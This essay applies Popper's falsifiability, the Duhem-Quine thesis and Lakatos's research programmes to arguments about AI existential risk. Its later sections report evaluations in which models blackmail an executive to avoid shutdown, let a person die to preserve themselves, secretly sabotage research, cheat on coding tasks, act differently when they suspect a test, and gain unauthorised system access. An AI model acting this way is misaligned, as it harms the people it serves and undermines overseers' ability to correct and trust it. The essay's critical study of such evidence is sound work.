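# Duhem, Quine, Lakatos and Feyerabend on falsification, and whether AI risk claims are scientific

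## Popper's test and the charge that AI risk claims fail it

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. In the 1930s the Vienna-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) proposed falsifiability as the criterion that separates science from everything else, and it is probably still the best-known idea in the philosophy of science. Critics now apply it to the argument that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. They say the argument is not science because no observation could count against it.

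A generation before Popper, the physicist Pierre Duhem recognized that testing a theory is more complicated than getting a single yes or no. The philosophers W. V. Quine, Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend later raised further objections to the simple view of falsification. Whether the charge against AI risk claims is right depends partly on how much of Popper's idea withstands these objections.

### Swans, stars and risky predictions

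Popper called the question of what separates science from non-science the problem of demarcation. Popper (1957), in *Science*, traced it to Vienna in 1919. Albert Einstein's new theory of gravity implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so stars near the sun should appear shifted slightly outward during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed an eclipse that year and found the shift. The risk in this prediction impressed Popper, because photographs that clearly showed no shift would have refuted the theory.

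The psychologies of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler ran no such risk. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could explain the first man's act by repression and the second's by sublimation. An Adlerian could explain both by feelings of inferiority. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit his theory, and Adler explained it on the spot without having seen the child. Admirers saw this ability to explain every case as a strength, but Popper came to think it was the theories' weakness, because nothing that happens can support a theory that fits whatever happens.

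There is a point of plain logic behind this. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, since the next one may be black, but one black swan refutes it. Write T for a theory and O for an observation it predicts:

If T, then O.
Not O.
So, not T.

That inference is valid, but inferring T from a successful prediction (if T then O; O; so T) is invalid, because a rival theory may also predict O.

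The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists, since one sighting would prove such a claim but no amount of searching can refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns, where failing to find one in one place leaves open that there is one somewhere else. Popper therefore considered existence claims unscientific on their own, but accepted them as parts of a larger theory with more content. For example, chemists searched for element 72 without success until Niels Bohr's theory of the atom predicted what properties it should have. They then found it and named it hafnium.

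People often harden Popper's view into what philosophers call naive falsificationism: a theory is scientific only if a single failed prediction could refute it, and scientists must drop it when one does. Popper didn't hold that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry explains that for him one genuine counter-instance is logically enough to refute a theory, but is never enough in practice because the observation itself may be wrong. He also had a reply to Duhem about which repairs to a theory are fair. He didn't think unfalsifiable claims were nonsense, or false. By his account, Copernicus's claim that the earth goes round the sun was untestable at first, and became science once astronomers had worked out how to test it. Popper thought testability came in degrees, and that a theory is better the more it forbids.

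### Four claims inside the AI risk argument

The argument for AI risk has several parts, and some are much more testable than others. It is therefore clearer to ask whether each of four claims is falsifiable than to ask this of "AI risk" as a whole.

1. The capability claim: AI will far exceed human abilities. A long stall in progress, with money and effort still pouring in, would count against it.
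2. The training claim: training does not reliably instil the goals that developers intend. (Researchers call the result misalignment: an AI system's having goals or dispositions that differ from those its developers intended.) What would count against it is system after system that keeps to its intended goals far outside the situations it met in training, including when it has an opening to do otherwise and no sign that anyone is watching.
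3. The power-seeking claim: capable goal-directed systems tend to seek power and resist correction. Suppose agents with long tasks and real chances to grab resources or dodge a shutdown kept getting more capable without getting any keener to do either. That would count against it.
4. The catastrophe claim: together these lead to human extinction or disempowerment.

The first three claims concern systems that people can build and examine, so ordinary evidence bears on them, although people already disagree about what the misbehaviour of existing models shows. None can be refuted as simply as "all swans are white". "Will" gives no date, and "reliably" and "tend to" allow exceptions, so someone has to supply a deadline or a rate before an observation can contradict the claims, as is routine in any science that uses statistics.

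The catastrophe claim is harder to test because it concerns a single future event, with no comparable cases from which to estimate how often such an event occurs. If the claim is true, there may be no one left to confirm it. Humanity's survival so far does not refute it, since the claim is about what happens once systems of a certain kind exist.

The last of these difficulties matters least for Popper's purposes, though it sounds the most damning. His criterion requires only that some observation could refute a claim, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could confirm it. The catastrophe claim would be refuted if somebody built machines far more capable than people, with unintended goals and a tendency to seek power, and humans were still in charge a century later. Strictly speaking, then, the claim passes, but its one decisive test would require building the machines it warns against.

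Whether a claim can be falsified also depends on its wording. "AI will destroy us one day" has the same problem as the unicorn claim, because every year of survival leaves all the later years open. "There is an 80% chance of catastrophe" is compatible with either outcome, and so is a sceptic's 5%. The remaining option, which worked for hafnium, is to tie the claim to a wider theory with consequences that people can check sooner. The argument then depends mostly on the first three claims.

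Some evidence suggests that people do disagree over these links in the argument. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises, and compared 209 conclusions about existential risk. Opposing guests differed over forecasts and causes, but rarely over present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks lasting control is impossible, agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are only a small part of the field, but if the pattern holds more widely, a fact about today's systems will affect the argument only when combined with a claim about what such facts lead to.

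### The charge

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the charge in "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June 2023 on the website of a16z, the firm he co-founded. He thinks the idea of AI deciding to kill people is a category error because software isn't alive and so doesn't want anything. He then calls the worriers' position non-scientific and asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. He says the only answer he hears is that he can't prove it won't happen.

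The two quoted questions are Popper's, and they are fair. The third is a practical question about warning signs. But Andreessen moves from "non-scientific" to a comparison with apocalyptic cults, which Popper's criterion doesn't justify, as the case of Copernicus shows. He also doesn't apply the questions to his own claims. His essay opens by saying that AI will not destroy the world, which could be refuted only if the world were destroyed.

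In November 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) made a more careful version of the charge. It criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for two decades. The three critics have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin by noting that their own critics expect the company's work to destroy the world. They summarise the book as arguing that AIs trained with anything like current methods will have preferences very different from human ones and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

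Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory with some evidence behind it. They do not ask to see an existing hostile superintelligence, a demand they write "would be unreasonable". They raise three separate objections about theory and evidence.

One objection, in line with Popper's complaint, is that the theory makes no testable predictions about systems earlier than superintelligence, which leaves it "functionally unfalsifiable". The word "functionally" is accurate because the catastrophe claim does rule out some outcomes, but none that anyone could observe in time to act on the result.

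Another complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares say every new piece of evidence is compatible with what they thought all along. According to Barnett and colleagues, they didn't predict language models, or that AI as capable as today's would be easy to make friendly, and neither surprise led them to concede anything. The last complaint is that the theory explains data only after the fact.

These last two are about a track record. Settling them takes a history of what the book's authors said, what then happened and what they changed, so checking what the book rules out isn't enough. Popper worried about rescues of this sort, and he accused Marxists of reinterpreting both their theory and the evidence after their predictions had failed. But Lakatos made the record over time, and with it the demand for advance predictions, the main thing to judge.

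The complaints are also hard to reconcile with another passage in the same essay. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone, although that is what the theory "would most naturally predict". If so, the theory has a consequence for present systems that looks false, which means it can't be untestable. The charitable reading is probably that the essay is criticizing two theories, a testable one that the book suggests and a looser one that its authors fall back on when pressed (a chatbot trained to act friendly, they answer, will act friendly whatever its goals). But then the real objection is to the switch between theories, which is the second complaint again.

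### Two replies that accept Popper's terms

A defender might look for testable consequences that the critics have missed. There is a precedent in the debate over Freud's theory, Popper's favourite example of an unfalsifiable theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued that the theory is falsifiable, and that philosophers who found nothing testable in it hadn't looked closely enough at its content. Two other replies concern whether critics of the AI risk argument apply Popper's standard evenly, rather than the content of the argument itself.

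The first comes from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In 2016 two of his colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, gave a seminar attacking the idea that superintelligent machines might arrive within a century or so. Häggström, whose book was one of their targets, replied in a 2017 blog post. He compared the hypothesis that superintelligence is hard and out of human reach by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck, with the hypothesis that it is within reach by 2100 if progress continues unhampered. He says Lappin and Dubhashi treated superintelligence like the black swan, assuming there are none until somebody produces one. They dismissed anything offered in its favour as "mere logical possibility".

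Häggström then imagines an opponent who takes the opposite view. This person argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, something must be blocking it, perhaps a theorem showing that only blind search through an astronomical number of designs could find one that works. Nobody has exhibited such an obstacle, so the opponent concludes that superintelligence is on its way until somebody does. Häggström considers this argument exactly as arbitrary as his colleagues' position, and thinks both hypotheses should carry the same burden of proof. He coins the term "vulgopopperianism" for the habit of picking a favourite hypothesis and placing the whole burden of proof on its rival.

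This seems right, and Popper could have agreed with it. The swan asymmetry tells us which of two claims an observation could refute. It is silent on which to believe in the meantime, and Popper denied that any number of white swans makes "all swans are white" even probable. Besides, once there is a date, either hypothesis can fail. A superintelligence in 2060 would refute the first, and none by the end of 2100 would refute the second. (Each has a loophole, luck in the one case and hampered progress in the other, so a worldwide ban on AI research would spare the second hypothesis its test.)

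It is less clear how far the argument extends, because Häggström's pair concerns only the capability claim. The catastrophe claim also depends on the training and power-seeking claims, so it could be wrong in more ways and may well need more evidence. Confident dismissal needs evidence too. When Dubhashi likened the worry about AI to the fear that a black hole at the CERN particle accelerator would destroy the world, Häggström answered that physicists had responded to that fear with detailed arguments that the probability was tiny, and that he knew of nothing comparable for AI.

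Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, argues that a claim is unfalsifiable only relative to a rival that makes the same predictions. Suppose a dog is sitting in a burning room, and someone warns that the fire will spread, the room will get hotter and the dog will die. These are risky predictions if the rival view is that the fire will go out. But an optimist might agree about the fire and the heat and still expect the dog to survive somehow. Those two views can't be tested against each other until the very end, so the optimist's is just as unfalsifiable as the pessimist's.

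Kokotajlo thinks those who warned of disaster made risky predictions relative to the many people who thought human-level AI would not come in their lifetimes, or would stay a mere tool. But in his view, they and a sceptic who now expects the same machines and a happier ending make no risky predictions relative to each other. When two views agree about everything observable so far, he says, people have to use other means to judge between them, such as examining each side's assumptions and comparing how simple the models are.

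Martin Randall objected that falsifiability is not symmetric in this way. Suppose one theory implies that the sky is green, another that it is not green, and a third that it could be either. Looking at the sky can refute either of the first two but not the third, whichever theory the third is compared with. Similarly, a return tomorrow would refute "Jesus will not come again", but another uneventful day would not refute "Jesus will come again". Kokotajlo replied that each uneventful day is slight evidence against a return, that enough of them come close to a refutation, and that hardly any accepted theory meets the stricter test of flat contradiction by an observation. Randall answered that a hypothesis that allows everything its rivals allow, and more, is still less exposed to refutation than they are.

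Popper's definition supports Randall, because what a theory forbids doesn't depend on which rivals it is compared with. But Kokotajlo is right that an observation both sides expected can't favour either of them. So the evidence to date may favour neither side in the AI debate, even if one side's view is more open to refutation. The view that AI will behave well until it is strong enough to win and will then kill everyone forbids almost nothing before the end. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which people notice problems and fix them, which forbids a sudden jump from harmless to unstoppable. Their view is more testable, at least until the other side says what the training and power-seeking claims rule out in existing systems.

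Being more testable doesn't make a claim more likely to be true, though. Popper insisted that the more a theory forbids, the less probable it is, because it can be wrong in more ways. Someone deciding how worried to be about AI wants to know how likely the risk claims are to be true, and Popper's test wasn't meant to measure that.

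## Duhem and Quine on what a failed prediction refutes

A black swan refutes "all swans are white" in one step. That rarely works for a scientific theory, because most theories don't predict anything observable by themselves. Newton's laws of motion and gravity don't imply that a planet will be in a particular place tonight. To work that out, an astronomer also has to assume how many planets there are, how heavy they are, and that no force except gravity matters. A further assumption of this kind, which a theory needs before it predicts anything observable, is an auxiliary hypothesis. If T is the theory and A1 to An are the auxiliaries, the inference becomes:

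If T and A1 and ... and An, then O.
Not O.
So, at least one of T, A1, ..., An is false.

This is as valid as Popper's version, but its conclusion is weaker. Something in the group is wrong, and logic doesn't show which member it is. Duhem made this point about physics in the early 1900s, and Quine extended it in 1951. The claim that hypotheses are tested only in groups, and so face this problem, is now known as the Duhem-Quine thesis.

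Duhem's thesis that a hypothesis can't be tested in isolation doesn't hold for every hypothesis. In *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, the philosopher Donald Gillies (1995) gives the example of Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. If enough observed positions of a planet don't lie on such an ellipse, the law is false. One transcript could likewise refute the claim "This model never blackmails anyone". The claim that training does not reliably instil the goals developers intend is more like Newton's laws, which can be tested only together with other assumptions. Nobody can observe a model's goals directly, so any test depends on assumptions about how goals show up in behaviour.

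### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the orbit they had calculated for it. Either Newton's theory or one of the auxiliary assumptions was false. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier guessed that the false assumption was the number of planets. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted position.

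Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the predicted one. The point at which the planet comes closest to the sun moves forward a little faster than Newton's theory allows. Gillies gives the astronomer Simon Newcomb's 1898 figure for the excess, 41.24 seconds of arc per century, which is less than an eightieth of a degree. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun, but no such planet exists. This time Newton's theory was at fault. Einstein's general relativity, which replaced it, gives an excess of 42.89 seconds, well within Newcomb's margin of error.

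Le Verrier twice defended Newtonian gravity by proposing an unseen planet, but only Neptune existed. He could not have told from the logic alone that the second proposal would fail, and after his success with Neptune, proposing Vulcan was probably reasonable.

Duhem thought that scientists use "good sense" to choose what to revise. His example was the dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault's experiment showed the opposite. Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the particle theory for years by adjusting its auxiliary assumptions, then gave it up. He could have adjusted them again without contradicting himself, but Duhem thought that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

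Duhem's appeal to good sense describes what good scientists do without explaining how to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* entry cites Neptune and Vulcan as a sign that good sense offers little help with the problem. Duhem's own record is not encouraging either. In 1915 he dismissed relativity as an aberration of the German mind, although his philosophy readily allowed for replacing Newton's physics.

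Quine's thesis is much broader. Duhem applied his to physics and thought physiology, for example, was different. Quine applied his to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic, and held that any statement can be kept "come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs. Someone who sees no brick houses on Elm Street, but is determined to believe there are some, could decide that he is on the wrong street or hallucinating. Quine didn't recommend this, and thought people normally change as little as they can and prefer to give up their less central beliefs first.

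Gillies mostly sides with Duhem about the size of the group. The calculation for Uranus used many assumptions, but none about bees making honey, so its failure gave nobody a reason to doubt the biology of bees. This matters for AI because a surprising test result usually has a few possible explanations, which people can investigate.

### What Popper and Laudan would allow

Popper knew of Duhem's problem and answered it with the rule that scientists may introduce a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable. The rule excludes ad hoc changes, which save a theory from a failed prediction but yield no new testable prediction.

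The Neptune hypothesis satisfies Popper's rule because astronomers could use it to work out where to point a telescope. The Vulcan hypothesis does too, because the rule requires only that people can find out if an excuse is false, and with Vulcan they did. Gillies takes his example of an excuse that fails the rule from an argument by the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Under Newton's first law, a body with no force acting on it keeps a constant velocity. If such a body seems to speed up, a defender of the law can always blame invisible molecules that nobody has detected.

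Larry Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, replies to Quine that what logic permits need not be reasonable. We can always make a theory consistent with the evidence by dropping whichever auxiliary assumption led to the failed prediction. But that auxiliary usually helped to explain other things, and dropping it loses those explanations and the support they gave. Replacing it with one that implies what was actually observed would be better, but Laudan says nobody has proved that such a replacement always exists. Even if it did, accepting it might be less reasonable than giving up the theory.

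Laudan's point about what someone must give up to save a theory applies to AI. Someone could protect the training claim from every good test result by saying that tests are no evidence about a model's goals. They would then have to give up the bad test results as well, which are much of the evidence for the claim.

### How to share the blame

Probability theory offers a more exact version of good sense. The philosopher Jon Dorling showed in 1979 how to use it to divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and its auxiliaries. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

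Let T be the training claim as it applies to some model, and give it a probability of 0.5. Let A be the auxiliary "this test would expose bad goals if they were present", and suppose it is independent of T. If T and A are both true, the model has only a 0.05 chance of a clean result. Otherwise the chance is 0.95, either because there is nothing to find or because the test would miss it. Now the model gets a clean result. If A had a probability of 0.9 beforehand:

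P(clean | T) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14
P(clean | not T) = 0.95
P(T | clean) = (0.5 × 0.14) / (0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.13

The probability of the training claim falls from 0.5 to about 0.13, while that of A falls only from 0.9 to 0.83. If A had started at 0.3, because people already doubted the test, P(clean | T) would be 0.68 and the training claim would fall to about 0.42. Two people who start out equally confident in the training claim and see the same result can therefore reasonably end up with different confidence in it if they trust the test to different degrees.

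Strong prior belief has a similar effect. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.95 for the training claim and 0.9 for the test's reliability ends up at about 0.74 and 0.47, so most of the blame falls on the test. Blaming the test is legitimate, but it can't go on for long. If the model then passes a different test, whose reliability is independent of the first one's and also starts at 0.9, the probability of the training claim drops from 0.74 to about 0.29. Repeating the original test would do much less, because any flaw in it would still be there. A second clean result from that test would lower the probability to 0.66, and no number of repeats would bring it below 0.65.

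The same arithmetic applies to a sceptic who thinks a model has the goals its developers intended and then sees it misbehave in a test. The auxiliary assumption here is that the test shows how the model would act in practice.

### Six cases and two readings

Yudkowsky and Soares list six examples of worrying behaviour in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website of their book:

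1. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, tried to write self-spreading malware and left itself secret notes.
2. Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
4. Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
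5. ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
6. Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They say an "alien drives" theory predicts exactly this. On that theory, models have strange drives that align with helpfulness under typical conditions but diverge from it elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues, who called the book unfalsifiable, answer that all six behaviours are distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a real person. They think the list supports a "human drives" theory instead, and add that the behaviour is rare.

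A forum commenter who signs as S.K. disputes this. Grok's instructions told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, but S.K. argues that almost no ordinary person would respond to that by playing MechaHitler. S.K. also thinks human drives would be little comfort, since the Germans who committed genocide had them.

The list can't settle this dispute, because neither side said beforehand which behaviour would count as alien and which as human. Yudkowsky and Soares have better evidence in some stranger cases on the same web page, such as a model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. But the training claim doesn't depend on which side is right. It concerns whether developers get the goals they intend, and it is hard to believe any developer intended the behaviour on this list. Whether the drives are alien or human matters more to the catastrophe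 claim.

Good behaviour by AI models is harder for Yudkowsky and Soares to explain. They answer that a chatbot trained to act friendly will do so whatever its goals, and that a model role-playing a sea captain doesn't become one. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about anyone's good behaviour. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence of a plot.

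Both have a point. Friendly chat may tell us little about a model's goals, but we would need separate evidence to show that the goals are bad. Blackmail may also be role-play, just as friendliness may be. Yudkowsky and Soares partly admit this when they write that the models in the second case showed, "or at least acted out", a willingness to kill.

### The blackmail experiment

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study, tested 16 models from several developers by giving them control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The study measured how often each model used the affair to blackmail him. Fortune (2025) reported rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

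An obvious excuse for the models is that they knew they were being tested. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in about 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This counts against the sceptic's excuse, and it helps a believer who suspects that some models pass tests because they recognise them.

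It isn't conclusive, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model said and couldn't be sure what it believed. Later results are mixed. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers told one specially trained model that the scenario was real. It blackmailed in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where they put the statement, compared with 13 of 120 without it. But this model had rarely voiced suspicion to begin with, so there was little for the statement to change. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, studied a different scenario, in which one model secretly sabotaged its users' research. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. There are too few runs to show much, but they give no sign that suspicion made the model behave better.

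Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, make a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They think both fields relied too much on anecdotes, lacked proper controls and a clear theory, and described behaviour in terms that assumed too much about the mind behind it.

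Summerfield and colleagues object that the blackmail scenario closed off other ways for the model to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure. The scenario therefore shows that models can blackmail, but provides little evidence of how often they would do so in less contrived circumstances. They compare the model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage doesn't predict what he will do at home. For studies that give a model conflicting instructions, they suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless story as a control. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. They say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

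I think the criticism shows that a blackmail rate of 96% in a scenario built to produce blackmail is no guide to the rate anywhere else. A single blackmail email is still enough to refute "this model never blackmails", however contrived the scenario.

### Excuses that people can check

In the ape language studies, a sceptic's excuse turned out to be right. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to teach a chimpanzee named Nim sign language, reviewed recordings of Nim with his trainers and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Anyone could check this on the recordings without first deciding whether apes can learn language.

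Anthropic has done something similar with the role-play excuse. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several explanations of the blackmail, including that training had accidentally rewarded it. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. That training had consisted mostly of chat, so they thought that a model handling email in a dramatic situation fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI. If so, different stories should change the behaviour. When the researchers trained a model on fiction about well-behaved AIs and documents about the character they wanted Claude to have, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

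The sceptics' excuse therefore has some support, but it doesn't make the behaviour harmless. A model that controls a real email account sends real emails even when it is acting out a story. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a separate exercise, in which a model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off are a poor guide to everyday use, but a test setting is a weak excuse for real damage.

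Believers also have an excuse with some support. Euronews (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that its later models "never" blackmail, which looks like the clean result in the example above. How much this counts against the training claim depends on whether the test would still expose bad goals. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios resembling the test, yet still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios, so A deserves a low probability for that model. The later models didn't train on such scenarios and did better in unfamiliar situations, so their clean results are stronger evidence against the training claim.

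*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that re-running two of the 2025 scenarios produced mostly refusals, and concludes that a real test needs harder, less public scenarios. That conclusion is reasonable if somebody then builds the harder test and accepts the result, but it becomes ad hoc if every clean result leads only to a demand for another test.

An auxiliary is respectable when people can check it independently of the theory it protects. Researchers can check whether a test would expose bad goals by training a bad goal into a model and seeing whether the test finds it. If it doesn't, believers are right to discount a clean result from that test. If it does, they should take the next clean result more seriously. The claim that a model's "real goals will appear only when it is strong enough to win" can't be checked independently until someone says what would show it to be false before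 then. Neither can the claim that "it's all role-play", if the speaker would say the same about anything a model did.

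## Lakatos on judging a line of research by its advance predictions

One excuse for a failed prediction may be fair, as the search for Vulcan was, but a long run of excuses is more suspicious. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) worked out a way to judge the whole run. He was a Hungarian philosopher who fled to Britain in 1956 and joined Popper at the London School of Economics. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, argued that it makes sense to ask whether a series of theories is scientific, but not whether a single theory is, because only a series has a record.

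### How the method works

A research programme, in Lakatos's sense, is a series of theories that share central claims, which he called the hard core. For Newton's programme, these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravity. A programme also has a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses around the core, such as hypotheses about how many planets there are and how telescopes work. When a prediction fails, scientists in the programme change something in the belt and leave the core alone. Lakatos called this rule the negative heuristic.

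A programme also has a positive heuristic, which is a plan for developing the belt. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, used Newton's work as the example. Newton started with a single point-like planet going round a fixed sun. This contradicted his third law, under which the planet must also pull on the sun, so he made both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave them size, set them spinning and included their pull on one another. Newton knew his early versions were false, and roughly what would replace them, so he learned very little when one of their predictions failed.

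So far this could excuse any amount of stubbornness, but Lakatos sets two conditions. Each new version of the theory must predict a novel fact, roughly an observation that nobody would otherwise have expected, and some of those predictions must come true. Lakatos calls a programme progressive if it meets both conditions, and degenerating if its changes only explain away failures or its new predictions keep failing.

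Lakatos imagined a planet that strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian proposes that a small unseen planet is responsible and builds a bigger telescope to find it. If nothing turns up, he proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding it and sends a satellite to look for the cloud. If there is no cloud, he blames the satellite's instruments. Each step meets the first condition because it gives people something new to look for. The second condition is looser and requires only occasional discoveries, but the programme would be degenerating if it made none.

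Lakatos held that "there is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory". He required the better theory to explain what the old one got right and to predict novel facts, some of them confirmed.

### Two long waits and a bad record

Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury didn't move as Newton's theory required, and they kept the theory anyway. Lakatos thought this was reasonable. They had nothing better until Einstein, and Newton's theory had let them find Neptune and predict when Halley's comet would return.

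The followers of Copernicus had to wait much longer. If the earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year against more distant ones, an effect called parallax. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but nobody could find the shift, and his followers said the stars were too far away for it to show. That was an excuse, but it implied that good enough instruments would reveal the shift, and in 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured it for the star 61 Cygni. Astronomers had accepted that the earth goes round the sun long before then because of other successes, above all Newton's physics.

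Lakatos's contrasting case was Marxism. In a lecture quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he listed its bold early predictions: that workers would become poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrial country, and that socialist states would have no revolutions and no conflicts with each other. All of these predictions failed. Marxists explained each failure, but Lakatos complained that they did so only afterwards and that their explanations predicted nothing new. He was hardly a neutral judge, since he had been a committed Stalinist in Hungary and later wanted a criterion that would put Soviet Marxism outside science, but anyone can check whether the predictions he listed failed.

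Such a verdict can also be premature. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos, judged that the research programme attributing group differences in IQ to environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn showed large rises in IQ from one generation to the next, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

### What makes a fact novel

At first Lakatos counted a predicted fact as novel only if nobody knew it beforehand. Awkwardly, this gave general relativity no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew about. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed, and Lakatos accepted, that a known fact can count as novel if no rival predicts it and the theorist didn't design the theory's core to explain it. Einstein had designed general relativity to solve other problems, so Mercury's orbit now counted. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, describes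 how philosophers moved from the first definition to the second over the following decade.

The reason for the second definition is that a theorist can make even a false theory fit a fact by adjusting it. A false theory is less likely to fit a fact the theorist never used. Not everyone thinks the difference matters. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, counts Leibniz, Duhem and Popper among those who thought that evidence known beforehand supports a theory less, and John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who disagreed.

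Zahar's definition seems better in principle but is harder to apply. Anyone can look up when a prediction appeared, but finding out which facts a theorist used to build a theory may take historical research.

### The AI risk argument as a research programme

The argument for AI risk also has parts its defenders protect and parts they change, though they might divide it differently than this report does. The hard core consists of the training claim (training does not reliably instil intended goals) and the power-seeking claim (capable goal-directed systems tend to seek power and resist correction). The belt contains claims about when and by what route superintelligence will arrive, and how fast progress will be on the way. If superintelligence comes ten years late, or by a route nobody foresaw, both core claims may still be true.

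AI risk research also has something like a positive heuristic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes research on "model organisms", a name borrowed from biologists' work on fruit flies. Researchers try to produce misalignment in real models under controlled conditions, to see how easily it appears and which remedies work.

On Lakatos's account, protecting the core from refutation is legitimate, so Andreessen's question about what would falsify the hypothesis matters less than what people who hold these claims have predicted that others did not.

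### Ngo asks for predictions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky much the same thing in September 2021, in a written conversation they later published. Yudkowsky's case relies on expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely they are. He thinks any AI that is good enough at solving new problems will work roughly like this. Ngo wanted to know what the theory had successfully predicted.

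Yudkowsky said that this "doesn't tend to happen a lot", because people had already made the theory's predictions on shallower grounds. He compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy things associated with reproduction, such as orgasms. An imaginary objector called Simplicio replies that everybody already knew that, so it isn't an advance prediction. Yudkowsky thinks Simplicio forgets that if evolution hadn't shaped our minds, we might just as well have wanted to roll down hills.

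Ngo agreed that fitting known data is evidence. But the theory of evolution has also led people to new predictions, and he expected the same of any theory as deep as Yudkowsky believed his own to be. He added that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits the facts they already have, and that science's only reliable protection against this is to make predictions that could fail. His example was evolutionary psychology, which many people had misapplied.

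Yudkowsky replied that he would love a theory with detailed, confirmed advance predictions, but he had only two big examples of general problem-solving to reason from, natural selection and humans. He said that people who refuse to reason from them end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. He also complained that critics demand advance predictions selectively. Ngo had praised Paul Christiano's arguments for gradual AI progress, and Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had checked what those arguments predicted.

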